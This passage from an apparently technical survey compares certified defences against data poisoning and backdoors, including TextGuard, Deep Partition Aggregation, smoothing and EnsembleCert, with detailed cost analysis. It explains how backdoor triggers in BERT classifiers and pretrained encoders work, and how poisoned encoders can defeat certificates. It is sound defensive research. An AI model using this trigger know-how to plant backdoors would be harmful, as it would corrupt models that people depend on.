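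*Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also avoids repeated training. It defends against backdoors planted in a language model during pretraining, when the defender usually has no access to the poisoned data. The defender fine-tunes one model and adds random noise to its weights to produce the sample of models. The method also randomly edits the input text, concentrating on the passages a search found most vulnerable. It needs only one fine-tuning run, but every prediction requires many passes through the model.

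### Combining subsamples with noise

In October 2026, Rose and Oprea published a general method for certifying ensembles that combine random subsamples with noise on the images, the labels and the test input. Bagging, *RAB* and BagFlip are special cases. The defender states how many training examples the attacker can alter and by how much, and the method computes the certificate for the chosen noise. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

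Subsampling greatly reduces the noise a defence needs. If an attacker changes m images by up to a fixed amount, the noise in *RAB* has to grow in proportion to √m, because every classifier is trained on all m of them. A subsample of s random draws from n training images contains only about ms/n of the changed images, so the noise can be smaller by a factor of √(n/s), which is about 24 when s is 100 and n is 60,000.

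On the 1s and 7s of MNIST, *RAB* had essentially no certified accuracy once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training images with a backdoor, but Rose and Oprea certified over 45% of test images when the attacker could poison 2%, about 260 images.

The improvement over plain bagging was narrower. On MNIST, noise helped considerably when the attacker could change each image by no more than 1 in total size, but at a limit of 2 the certificates were nearly the same as bagging's. Label noise helped only on two-class tasks.

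These certificates took 10,000 training runs on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. In the earlier bagging example, going from 1,000 models to 10,000 would raise the certificate from 31 to 53 with a 60% vote, but by only seven with a unanimous vote. Rose and Oprea reduced the waiting time by training many models in parallel, but each certified prediction on MNIST still needs the votes of all 10,000 models.

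## TextGuard: three groups of words in place of thousands of groups of examples

Most of the certificates described so far weaken as the attacker poisons more examples. A backdoor attacker may poison thousands of texts with the same trigger, which is sometimes a single word. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the words among the classifiers instead of the texts. A trigger word then reaches only one classifier, however many texts contain it.

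### Dividing the words

TextGuard hashes each word into one of m groups, so the same word goes to the same group in every text. Each training text becomes m shortened texts, one per group, all with the original label. TextGuard sorts the words in each shortened text by their numbers in BERT's vocabulary, then trains one BERT classifier on each group with a fixed random seed. To classify a new text, it splits and sorts the text the same way, and each classifier votes on its own part.

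Suppose an attacker adds the meaningless word "cf" to film reviews and labels them positive. With three groups, the hash might split "the film is full cf of charm" into "the full cf", "film of" and "is charm", before the words in each group are sorted. Only the first classifier receives "cf", whether the attacker poisons ten reviews or a thousand. When the attacker later adds "cf" to a negative review, the other two classifiers receive the same words as they would have without it, so their votes don't change.

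Sorting protects against attackers who use a sentence structure as the trigger, such as the opening clause "when it comes to this film". The classifiers never see the original word order, so rearranging a text has no effect and only the added words can change the result.

A trigger of t different words can corrupt at most t groups. The certificate is therefore half the vote gap, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, but measured in trigger words instead of poisoned examples. Unlike Deep Partition Aggregation's certificate, it also covers the trigger in the test text.

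Every classifier trains on all the texts, but each text is only about 1/m as long, so a classifier needs about 1/m of the usual computation per text. If the classifiers make the usual number of passes, the ratios are roughly

training ratio = m × 1 × (1/m) × 1 = 1

prediction ratio = m × (1/m) = 1.

The actual ratios are somewhat higher because BERT adds two markers to every text. The average text in HSOL, a dataset of toxic and normal posts, has 14.3 words. If each word takes one position, the text fills about 16 positions when whole and 20 in total when split into three.

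### Three groups against 116

The HSOL dataset has 5,823 training texts, so an attacker who poisons 1% of them changes about 58. If each poisoned text can change one classifier's vote, a defence that groups whole texts needs at least 116 groups, even when every classifier agrees. TextGuard groups words instead, and three groups are enough against a one-word trigger if all three classifiers agree.

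Pei and colleagues' figure of 116 groups counts each poisoned text as one change. That is correct if the attacker inserts 58 new texts, but the attack they describe alters existing texts. Deep Partition Aggregation counts each altered text as two changes, so it would need at least 232 groups.

Pei and colleagues compared TextGuard with Deep Partition Aggregation and with bagging, which trains each classifier on texts drawn at random. They tuned the number of groups or draws for each method and used three A6000 graphics cards. The other two datasets are SST-2, with 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, and AG's News, with 108,000 training articles on four topics. The trigger is one word, and the attacker relabels the poisoned texts.

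| Dataset | Defence | Models | Certified accuracy, 1% poisoned | Certified accuracy, 10% poisoned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | TextGuard | 3 | 39.0% | 36.2% | 2.3 minutes |
| SST-2 | Deep Partition Aggregation | 200 | 0% | 0% | 10.4 minutes |
| SST-2 | Bagging | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 1.1 hours |
| HSOL | TextGuard | 3 | 62.3% | 60.1% | 1.9 minutes |
| HSOL | Deep Partition Aggregation | 200 | 12.4% | 0% | 12.8 minutes |
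| HSOL | Bagging | 1,000 | 5.2% | 0% | 1.5 hours |
| AG's News | TextGuard | 3 | 75.9% | 75.0% | 17.9 minutes |
| AG's News | Deep Partition Aggregation | 3,000 | 0% | 0% | 7.1 hours |
| AG's News | Bagging | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 2.8 hours |

Deep Partition Aggregation's only result above zero, 12.4%, depends on counting each altered text as one change. With 200 groups, no certificate can cover more than 100 changes, so counting 58 altered texts as 116 changes would have reduced that result to zero.

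The zeros in the 10% column follow from the settings. Poisoning 10% of HSOL means changing 582 texts, far more than a defender can certify against with 200 groups. The defender would need at least 1,164 groups of about five texts each. Bagging fails for a similar reason. Pei and colleagues drew at least ten texts per classifier, so at least 65% of possible classifiers would be trained on a poisoned text, and not even a unanimous vote could be certified.

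### Why 1,000 times fewer models saved only 24 times the time

On AG's News, Deep Partition Aggregation trained 1,000 times as many models as TextGuard but took only about 24 times as long. Each TextGuard model trained on all 108,000 articles, cut to about a third of their length, and took 17.9 minutes on its own graphics card. Each Deep Partition Aggregation model trained on only about 36 articles. Training all of them took 7.1 hours on three cards, or about 26 seconds of card time per model. A TextGuard model therefore took about 42 times as long to train, which offsets most of the thousandfold difference in the number of models.

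The training ratio is about 1 for both methods, so training can explain little of the 7.1 hours. Pei and colleagues did not break down the time, but their other results indicate where it may have gone. Deep Partition Aggregation took about 9 seconds per model on SST-2, 12 on HSOL and 26 on AG's News, even though each model trained on only 29 to 36 texts. These times rise almost linearly with the number of test texts (1,821, 2,485 and 7,600), which suggests that starting and training a model takes about four seconds and its votes take the rest.

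If so, most of the saving on AG's News came from prediction. The 3,000 models made 22.8 million predictions on the test articles, while five passes over the training set cover only 540,000 articles.

Starting many models has since become less burdensome. In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker needed less than 15 seconds on one graphics card for each of their 500 language models, although each was roughly ten times the size of BERT.

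### Compared with training one classifier

Pei and colleagues also timed TextGuard against an ordinary BERT classifier, but used a version without a certificate. This version first trains an ordinary classifier and looks for words that strongly influence it in many texts. It then divides only these suspicious words among the groups and trains every classifier on all the other words in their original order. At prediction time, each classifier receives the whole text, so a trigger can reach all of them.

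This version took 344 seconds on SST-2, 316 on HSOL and 5,950 on AG's News. Ordinary training took 126, 127 and 2,178 seconds, so TextGuard took 2.5 to 2.7 times as long. Five defences that offer no guarantees took between 4,401 and 6,702 seconds on AG's News.

Those ratios understate the computation. Pei and colleagues used nine groups on SST-2 and AG's News and seven on HSOL, and trained the classifiers in parallel. With nine groups, the training ratio is close to ten, because each of the nine classifiers sees most of every text and an ordinary classifier is also trained to find the suspicious words. The prediction ratio is nine.

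The two sets of timings give a rough estimate of the training time for the certified version with three groups, assuming the same type of graphics card and one card for ordinary training. On AG's News, each classifier took about half as long to train as the ordinary one, so all three took about 1.5 times as long. On SST-2 and HSOL, each took about as long as the ordinary classifier, so the total was about three times as long. Shortening texts that have only 14 to 19 words seems to save almost no time, probably because fixed work for each batch takes up most of the training time.

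### How far a few groups can go

With m groups, TextGuard can certify against at most (m − 1)/2 trigger words, rounded down if m is even. Three groups can therefore cover one trigger word, and seven can cover three. Certified accuracy also falls quickly before the number of trigger words reaches that limit. The table gives the 2023 results on HSOL with seven groups. The first column of results is for attackers who leave labels unchanged, and the others are for attackers who relabel some of the texts.

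| Trigger words | No labels changed | 10% relabelled | 20% relabelled | 30% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.9% | 76.1% | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 64.2% | 56.2% | 35.4% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.4% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 15.3% | 12.3% | 8.2% | 3.5% |

An ordinary classifier trained on data with 10% of the texts poisoned was right 96.9% of the time without a trigger and 0.1% of the time with one. Using seven groups therefore lowers accuracy without a trigger by about 20 percentage points, but guarantees just over half the texts against a one-word trigger.

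The length of the texts limits how many groups TextGuard can use. An average HSOL text has about 14 words, so with seven groups each classifier gets about two of them. A certificate against ten trigger words would need at least 21 groups, which leaves less than one word per classifier on average. Deep Partition Aggregation has a similar limit, but a defender can relax it by collecting more examples. More training texts would help TextGuard's classifiers learn, but they wouldn't increase the number of words each classifier gets from a text.

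Splitting also removes context. In "not a bad journey at all", the words "not" and "bad" end up in different groups with probability 2/3 when there are three groups and 6/7 when there are seven. Even if they end up in the same group, sorting may separate or reverse them. Pei and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for tasks such as question answering, where context is essential.

Pei and colleagues report that TextGuard handles this sentence correctly and reaches 89.3% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 80.7% for a classifier that ignores word order. But those results come from the version without a certificate. When they ran TextGuard's classifiers on split test texts from HSOL, accuracy fell from about 91% to 81%, and the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a whole sentence rose from 10% to 78%.

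The guarantee against relabelling is weaker than the table may suggest. Pei and colleagues measured it by changing the labels of randomly chosen texts in a clean dataset to the attacker's class, then training TextGuard on the result. The certificate proves that adding the trigger to those texts would not change the prediction, but it does not limit the damage from the changed labels. This is why accuracy without a trigger falls to 39.0% when 30% of the texts are relabelled.

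Pei and colleagues argue that TextGuard remains effective however the attacker selects the texts. This holds for the trigger's effect, since a word stays in its group wherever it appears. But an attacker could mislead the classifiers more by choosing which texts to relabel than by relabelling at random, and the measured accuracies do not cover that case. If the attacker leaves labels alone, the certificate compares the poisoned model directly with one trained on clean data, so this problem does not arise.

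### Certifying all the test texts together

A trigger corrupts the same groups in every text, so Pei and colleagues also certify the test texts jointly. For every possible set of t corrupted groups, they count how many test texts are guaranteed to still be classified correctly, and they report the lowest count.

On HSOL with seven groups and unchanged labels, this joint check raised certified accuracy from 61.4% to 64.2% against one word, from 33.3% to 40.0% against two, and from 10.8% to 15.3% against three. The 10.8% is the share of texts on which all seven classifiers voted for the correct class.

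The number of sets to check is

m! / (t! × (m − t)!).

For seven groups and three trigger words, that is 35 sets, so the check only requires recounting votes. For 21 groups and ten words, it is about 350,000, which is still practical, but for 51 groups and 25 words, it is about 250 trillion. With the 200 groups that Deep Partition Aggregation used on HSOL, a defender could not check every set and would need an optimisation solver, like those Chen and colleagues and Ooi used for image ensembles.

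### Matching the groups to the attacker's limit

TextGuard needs few groups because it assumes that the attacker uses few trigger words. It does not protect against an attacker who can add even one arbitrary text, since the words of that text may reach every group. With Deep Partition Aggregation, the same text affects only one vote. A defender should therefore divide the data by a unit, such as examples or words, that the attacker can change only a few of.

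Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, consider a network of sensors in which each sensor supplies one feature, or column, of a dataset. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter every example, but only in that sensor's column. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the columns into disjoint groups and trains one classifier on each group. A certificate of 4 means that the prediction stays the same even if an attacker changes any four features in every training example and in the test input.

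On CIFAR-10, where each of the 1,024 pixels counts as a feature, the median certificate was 13 pixels and accuracy was 62.4%. On a weather dataset with 128 features, the median certificate was four. The best way to group features depends on the data. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so giving each classifier pixels spaced evenly across the image raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points compared with random groups. Even spacing made no consistent difference on the weather data.

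Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method, feature partition aggregation, with randomized ablation, which trains one model and has it classify up to 100,000 copies of each input, with most features hidden at random. Randomized ablation protects only against changes to the test input. On one NVIDIA 3090 card, feature partition aggregation with 115 groups certified a CIFAR-10 image in 7.3 milliseconds, while randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds. Across four datasets, feature partition aggregation was 235 to 3,134 times as fast.

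Training was slower on images but faster on tables of data:

| Dataset | Groups | Time per model | All models | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 541 seconds | 3.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 544 seconds | 17.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| MNIST | 25 | 153 seconds | 1.1 hours | 15 minutes |
| MNIST | 60 | 161 seconds | 2.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Weather | 11 | 13 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 86 minutes |
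| Weather | 31 | 9 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 87 minutes |

On CIFAR-10, each model took the same time with 25 groups as with 115. Every model still processes a full-size image, with the pixels outside its group set to zero, so using fewer pixels does not reduce the computation. If the ordinary model has the same architecture and training schedule, the training ratio equals the number of groups. For the weather data, Hammoudeh and Lowd used decision trees, which need only the columns in their group and train quickly. Randomized ablation generally cannot use such trees.

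In Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, as in TextGuard, every classifier is trained on the label of every example, so one changed label could affect all the votes. Their main certificates therefore assume that the attacker does not change labels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a version that divides the labels among the classifiers, each of which treats the remaining examples as unlabelled and so has far fewer labels to learn from.

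### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. One version hashes each edge to a group, so adding or deleting an edge affects only one classifier. This works poorly if the attacker can add nodes, because one new node may bring many edges that fall into different groups. A second version puts all of a node's outgoing edges in one group, so a new node affects only one classifier however many edges it has.

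With 50 or 60 groups, the certificates covered up to 25 or 30 changes in total. On a dataset of protein graphs, grouping by edges certified 51.8% of test graphs against five changed edges, while bagging certified 20.5%. Against ten changed edges, grouping by edges certified 26.0% and bagging certified none. A change that the attacker repeats in many training graphs counts each time, unlike a trigger word in TextGuard, so this method needs many more groups. Li and colleagues warn that training and certification may each take the usual computation multiplied by the number of groups.

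Later certified defences for text have mostly taken other approaches. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defends against backdoors planted during pretraining, so it could not divide the poisoned texts into groups. It adds noise to the layers nearest the output of a single fine-tuned model instead of training many models, and reuses the same noisy copies of that model for every input.

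In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker went back to dividing whole examples to certify text generation, where a model has to learn how words follow one another. They list backdoors with triggers among the open problems.

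## Sharing one feature extractor among many small classifiers

TextGuard saves computation by using few groups. A defender who needs hundreds of groups can instead have the base classifiers share most of one network. The shared part, the feature extractor or encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called features. Each base classifier is a small final layer that takes these features as input. The extractor runs once per input however many classifiers vote, but the certificate holds only if the attacker cannot influence the extractor.

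### When sharing is safe

Suppose a defender wants to tell cats from dogs using two measurements of each animal. The first is about 0 for dogs and about 10 for cats. The second is 1 for every animal. The defender divides 100 examples into five groups, each with slightly more dogs than cats. To save computation, a shared layer keeps whichever measurement varies more across the whole training set, and five small classifiers train on its output. All five vote "cat" when shown a cat, so counting votes gives a certificate of 2.

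An attacker now inserts one example whose second measurement is 1,000. That measurement then varies far more than the first, so the shared layer keeps it and drops the useful one. All the real animals now have the same feature value, so each small classifier can only choose the most common class in its group, and all five vote for dog. Four of them never trained on the poisoned example, but it changed the features they trained on.

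The rule from Gosch and colleagues leads to the same result. A shared layer trained on all the data lets one poisoned example affect all k groups, so the ordinary certificate is divided by k. The ordinary certificate is at most about k/2, so dividing it by k leaves at most about 1/2, and the guarantee covers no poisoned examples.

This rules out most ensembles that share weights to save computation, such as one network with many output layers that all train together. A small shared part is no safer than a large one, so Levine and Feizi recomputed even the normalisation constants, which were only a few numbers, within each group.

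Sharing a feature extractor is safe when the attacker cannot affect it. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can train the extractor on the inputs without their labels. If the attacker can change anything in the dataset, the extractor must be trained on other data that the attacker could not change.

### Replacing the vote with a formula

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) uses fixed features to avoid training an ensemble. Its method predicts by majority vote over all the classifiers that could result from flipping each training label at random with probability q. The base classifier is simple enough that the vote can be calculated instead of sampled.

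For two classes labelled 0 and 1, they fit a linear function of the features to the labels by least squares. Its output for a test input is

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, and αᵢ depends on the features but not on the labels. The prediction is class 1 if the sum is at least ½. Flipping a label changes one yᵢ and leaves every αᵢ alone, so nothing needs retraining. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its average, then gives a lower bound p on the winner's share of the vote. The certificate is

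r = ⌊log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q / (1 − q)))⌋.

With q = 0.1, certifying 10 flips requires the share p to be within about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. To establish that by sampling, with a 0.1% risk of error, a defender would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ classifiers that all agreed. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter calculation that certifies about twice as many flips for the same p, but preparing it can take a lot of computation.

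For each prediction, the defender computes one αᵢ per training example. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and 128 features, that takes 6.4 million multiplications, far fewer than an extractor typically needs. On most datasets, Rosenfeld and colleagues saw no difference in time between certifying an input and classifying it with an ordinary neural network. CIFAR-10 took longer because the method compares its ten classes in pairs, but the comparisons can run in parallel.

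On CIFAR-10, the defence certified half the test images against 175 label flips. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish photographs, an attacker who flipped at most 23 labels could change over 99% of an undefended model's predictions. The defence correctly classified 81.3% of the test images and certified them against the same number of flips. The features for that test came from a network trained on ImageNet with all dogs and fish removed.

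They warn that learning features from poisoned labels could make the classifier less accurate. It would also void the certificate, because every αᵢ would then depend on the labels. Their own experiments have a similar but smaller problem. They stabilise the fit with a penalty, and they calculate its strength partly from how well the model fits the training labels. Flipped labels would therefore change the penalty and every αᵢ, and the formula does not account for this. Fixing the penalty's strength in advance would solve the problem.

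### Learning features from unlabelled images

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of Deep Partition Aggregation also defends against label flips, but it keeps the vote among base classifiers. Because the images are trustworthy, every base classifier can learn from all of them, and the defender divides only the labels into k groups.

Many semi-supervised methods use labelled and unlabelled examples together throughout training. With such a method, each of the k classifiers would process the whole dataset, so the training ratio would be about k. Levine and Feizi avoided this with SimCLR, which learns features without labels. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. They trained one such network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, then trained one linear layer per group for 100 epochs.

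Their 2020 results are below. The times leave out the training of the extractor.

| Groups | Labels per group | Base classifier accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certified robustness | Minutes per classifier | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 0.94 | 47 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 0.43 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | 0.33 | 330 |

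With 50 and 250 groups, the median certificate is at or just below the maximum possible with that many votes. In the supervised version, it was 9 with 50 groups and fell as groups were added. With a shared feature extractor, it keeps growing, because 50 labels are enough to train a fairly accurate linear layer on good features. On German traffic signs, 400 groups gave a median certificate of 176 and an accuracy of 95.8%.

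The times closely fit the formula for fixed overhead. With about 0.30 minutes of overhead per classifier and 32 minutes for processing the data, the formula gives 107 minutes for 250 groups. With 1,000 groups, overhead accounts for about 300 of the 330 minutes. Most of this overhead is avoidable, since a single program could train all the linear layers. The 32 minutes of data processing were probably spent passing every image through the extractor in each of the 100 epochs. Saving the features after one pass would reduce this to about 20 seconds, but the classifiers could not then train on freshly cropped images in every epoch.

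Training the extractor takes much more computation than training the small classifiers. SimCLR processes two versions of each image, so 1,000 epochs amount to 2,000 ordinary passes over the data. If an ordinary model with the same architecture trains for 200 epochs, training the defence takes about 10 times as much computation, regardless of how many groups the data is split into.

At prediction time, the input passes once through the extractor and then through k small layers:

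prediction ratio = 1 + k × (computation for one small layer) / (computation for the extractor).

Levine and Feizi's extractor is a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. It uses roughly 0.56 billion multiplications for a CIFAR-10 image and produces 512 features. A linear layer for ten classes adds 5,120 multiplications, so 1,000 such layers add about 5 million. The prediction ratio is about 1.01, compared with 1,000 for an ensemble of separate full-size networks. The 1,000 layers have about 5 million weights in total, less than half as many as the extractor.

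Correcting one label requires retraining one linear layer. Adding an image is harder because Levine and Feizi sort the images and assign them to groups by position, so a new image can move others to different groups. Assigning images by hash instead would avoid this. With 1,000 groups, hashing lowered the median certificate only from 392 to 387.

Sharing the extractor reduces computation, but the guarantee then covers only label flips. The extractor trains on every image, so one inserted or altered image could change all the votes. The method suits a defender who collects the images and pays outsiders to label them. It offers no guarantee in NIST's malware example, where attackers can supply the files.

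Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10, more than twice the 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues certified, also with SimCLR features. A specialised version of the ensemble for telling handwritten 1s from 7s classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues later reused Levine and Feizi's extractors for their white-box certificates.

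### Frozen pretrained encoders

A defender who uses an encoder that someone else has already trained no longer has to trust the inputs in their own dataset. If the encoder stays frozen, an inserted example affects only one small classifier, so the certificate can cover general poisoning of that dataset.

*FCert* (2024) compares defences that use features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. The times are averages per test image on a set of bird photographs. ProtoNet is an undefended classifier that picks the class whose average features are closest to those of the test image.

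| Method | Training (milliseconds) | Prediction (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 8.66 | 0.34 |
| One linear classifier | 112.30 | 0.52 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 10.13 | 0.41 |
| Bagging | 283.52 | 13.92 |
| FCert | 7.63 | 0.36 |

Deep Partition Aggregation takes only about a fifth longer than ProtoNet to train and to predict. Bagging takes 34 times as long as Deep Partition Aggregation to predict, so the number of classifiers can still matter even when each is small.

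For each class, FCert measures the distance from the test image to every training example, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the smallest average, without using any base classifiers. Suppose a class has ten examples at distances 1 to 10, and FCert discards four distances at each end. The remaining two average 5.5. An attacker who replaces two of the examples can raise that average no higher than 7.5 and lower it no further than 3.5. FCert certifies the prediction if the same class keeps the smallest average however the attacker spreads the changes over the classes.

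Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, improved on this by adding the distance between CLIP's features for images and for class names. They tested tasks with five classes and ten training examples per class. On CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, they certified 96% of test images against three poisoned examples, compared with 72% for FCert and 60% for Deep Partition Aggregation. Ten such tasks took 2.13 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 3.30 for Deep Partition Aggregation. None of the three methods certified any image against five poisoned examples, because ten examples per class are too few.

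To certify against more poisoned examples, Lai and colleagues limited how much the attacker could change each image and averaged the features of 1,000 noisy copies. On a larger set of photographs, this raised the time for ten tasks from 5.48 to 51.30 seconds. Removing the noise with a second network before encoding increased the time to 3,678 seconds, about an hour. The savings from a shared encoder depend on running it only once per image.

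A defender can also train a single final layer and prove a limit on how far poisoned examples could move its weights. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for retinal scans, starting with a network already trained on three of the four classes. It trains the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the fourth class and possibly poisoned. With about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy falls to that of the original network. The prediction ratio is 1, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that bounds of this kind can become useless after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

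### One adapter for each group

A language model usually needs more than a new final layer to learn a task. For their tool-use ensemble, Ghitu and Wicker used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each layer. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, an adapter of the size they used has 32,768 weights, 0.8% as many as the matrix. Five hundred adapters would take up about four times the space of the matrix, compared with 500 times for full copies.

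Adapters also reduce the memory needed for training, because the optimiser stores its working values only for the added weights. In their experiments on preference data, Ghitu and Wicker used two 48-gigabyte graphics cards to train ensembles based on models with up to four billion parameters. They also stored the pretrained weights at a reduced precision of 4 or 8 bits. Every training example must still pass through the whole model, so adapters save much more memory than computation.

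They save little computation at prediction time if every layer has one. The adapter in the first layer changes the input to all later layers, so the 500 models have almost no computation in common. When Ghitu and Wicker adapted only the last three of 16 layers, all the models could share the first 13. Counting layers, the prediction ratio is

(13 + 500 × 3) / 16 ≈ 95,

instead of 500. That should make prediction about 5.3 times as fast, close to the 5.9 times they measured. Even with unlimited groups, sharing 13 of 16 layers can't reduce the layer count by more than 16/3. The linear layers on CIFAR-10 avoid this limit because each is tiny compared with the extractor.

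Ghitu and Wicker also reduced how often each model has to run. To check whether an attacker could make the ensemble produce a given harmful sentence, they normally prompt every model again at each word fragment. Having the models vote on phrases of five fragments instead cut this work to about a fifth and gave similar guarantees.

### Poison in the pretraining data

Certificates for classifiers that use frozen encoders do not cover the pretraining data, and neither do those for Ghitu and Wicker's tool-use ensemble. Lai and colleagues assume the attacker can alter training images and labels for the new task, but not CLIP.

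Attackers can also plant backdoors in encoders. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests three such attacks, whose success rates reached about 98% in some cases without a defence. An attacker can, for example, make an encoder give any image with a trigger the features of a chosen class. Small classifiers trained entirely on clean data would then nearly all vote for that class for those images. The wide vote gap would produce a large certificate, but it would only guarantee that changes to the task's own dataset could not alter the prediction the attacker chose.

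## EnsembleCert: ten groups against a thousand

Black-box methods assume that one flipped label can change a classifier's vote. This may be nearly true of a classifier trained on 50 labels, but it is usually far too pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced EnsembleCert, a white-box method that calculates how many flips it would take to change each vote, then finds the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's prediction. In some of their tests, ten groups gave a stronger guarantee than a thousand.

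### From votes to flips

Suppose five classifiers choose between A and B, and A wins by four votes to one. Two votes must change to overturn the result, so the black-box certificate is one flip. Suppose the defender also knows that the four classifiers voting for A would need 10, 12, 15 and 20 flips in their own groups to switch to B. Changing two votes then takes at least 10 + 12 = 22 flips, so the white-box certificate is 21.

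A third class, C, gives the attacker more options. Suppose the classifier that needs 20 flips to switch to B needs only three to switch to C, while the others need at least as many flips for C as for B. Three flips then take a vote from A, and another ten move the first classifier to B, leaving A and B with two votes each. If ties go to B, these 13 flips change the prediction, so the certificate falls from 21 to 12.

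The defender therefore needs to know, for every classifier and every class, the fewest flips that would produce that vote. Finding the smallest attack is then an integer program, which minimises the total number of flips over all sets of votes that make a given rival class win. Trying every combination of votes is impractical, because ten classifiers and ten classes already allow ten billion combinations.

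Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the problem by requiring only that the rival overtake the original winner, even if it doesn't beat the other classes. If another class ends up with the most votes, the same flips also count as an attack in favour of that class. The simplification therefore doesn't change the smallest number of flips over all rivals, and the certificate is one less than that number.

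The simplified task is a version of the knapsack problem in which a packer chooses one item from each of several sets. Each classifier is a set of options for the attacker. If it votes for A, the attacker can leave the vote alone, move it to the rival, which closes the gap by two, or move it to whichever other class takes the fewest flips, which closes the gap by one. If it votes for a third class, moving the vote to the rival also closes the gap by one.

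The defender solves this with a table of the fewest flips needed to close the gap by each possible amount, and updates the table for one classifier at a time. In the two-class example, the entry for closing the gap by two is ten flips after the first update, and the entry for closing it by four is 22 flips after the second. With k groups, the table has on the order of k entries and the defender updates it k times, so the work grows with k² for each rival class. With ten classes, that is about 1,000 steps per prediction for 10 groups and 10 million for 1,000 groups, ignoring constant factors.

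### Counting the flips inside one classifier

Finding the number of flips for each vote is harder, because changing a label changes the trained classifier. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that a similar problem for linear classifiers is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is to find the fewest flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives a test input the class the attacker wants.

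To get a lower bound, they split the dataset into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This works because a classifier that fits the whole poisoned dataset must also fit every part of it. The splitting makes certification faster and doesn't change the classifier. In one case, they found that changing two labels out of thousands could make the classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4.

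LabelCert was the first exact certificate against poisoning for neural networks. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. It builds on the theory of very wide networks, whose training becomes more predictable as their layers grow wider. At infinite width, a network's predictions depend only on the training labels and the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs. Two inputs are similar if a training step on one would strongly affect the output for the other.

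With a suitable loss function, the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, its score for a test input is

α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a limit C. The sign of the score gives the class.

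Flipping one label can change all the weights, so LabelCert has to choose the flips and retrain the SVM within the same integer program. For two classes, the program has three yes-or-no variables per label, and solving it can take exponential time. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on networks of linked documents and similar data, with only 10 or 20 labelled nodes per class. Certifying a node took seconds to minutes with two classes and between one and 30 minutes with more, but the exact method was too slow to use on the seven-class Cora-ML network. A relaxed version took about 20 minutes per node there, and occasionally up to six hours.

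They also certified 50 nodes jointly on a two-class version of Cora-ML, which took 4.2 hours on average and in rare cases up to three days. With four of the 20 labels flipped, no prediction had an individual certificate, but the joint certificate guaranteed that over 40% of the predictions would stay the same under any single attack.

ScaLabelCert, which supplies the flip counts for EnsembleCert, avoids the retraining. Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that if C is small enough, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. C is small enough if, for every example, C times the sum of its absolute similarities to all the training examples is at most 1. The SVM then amounts to a weighted vote of the training labels, so flipping a label only reverses the sign of one term.

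Suppose the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 10. Flipping the label behind the 4 lowers the total to 2, and flipping one behind a 3 lowers it to −4, so two flips change the prediction and the certificate is 1. The attacker always does best by flipping the largest terms first, so the defender only has to sort them.

The same approach works for kernel regression, which is equivalent to an infinitely wide network trained with a squared-error loss. The weights of the training labels are then

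(Q + λI)⁻¹ q,

where Q holds the similarities between training examples, q holds their similarities to the test input, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of regularisation. A larger λ makes it harder for a few labels to sway the prediction. As in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear method, the weights do not depend on the labels, provided the defender chooses λ without using them.

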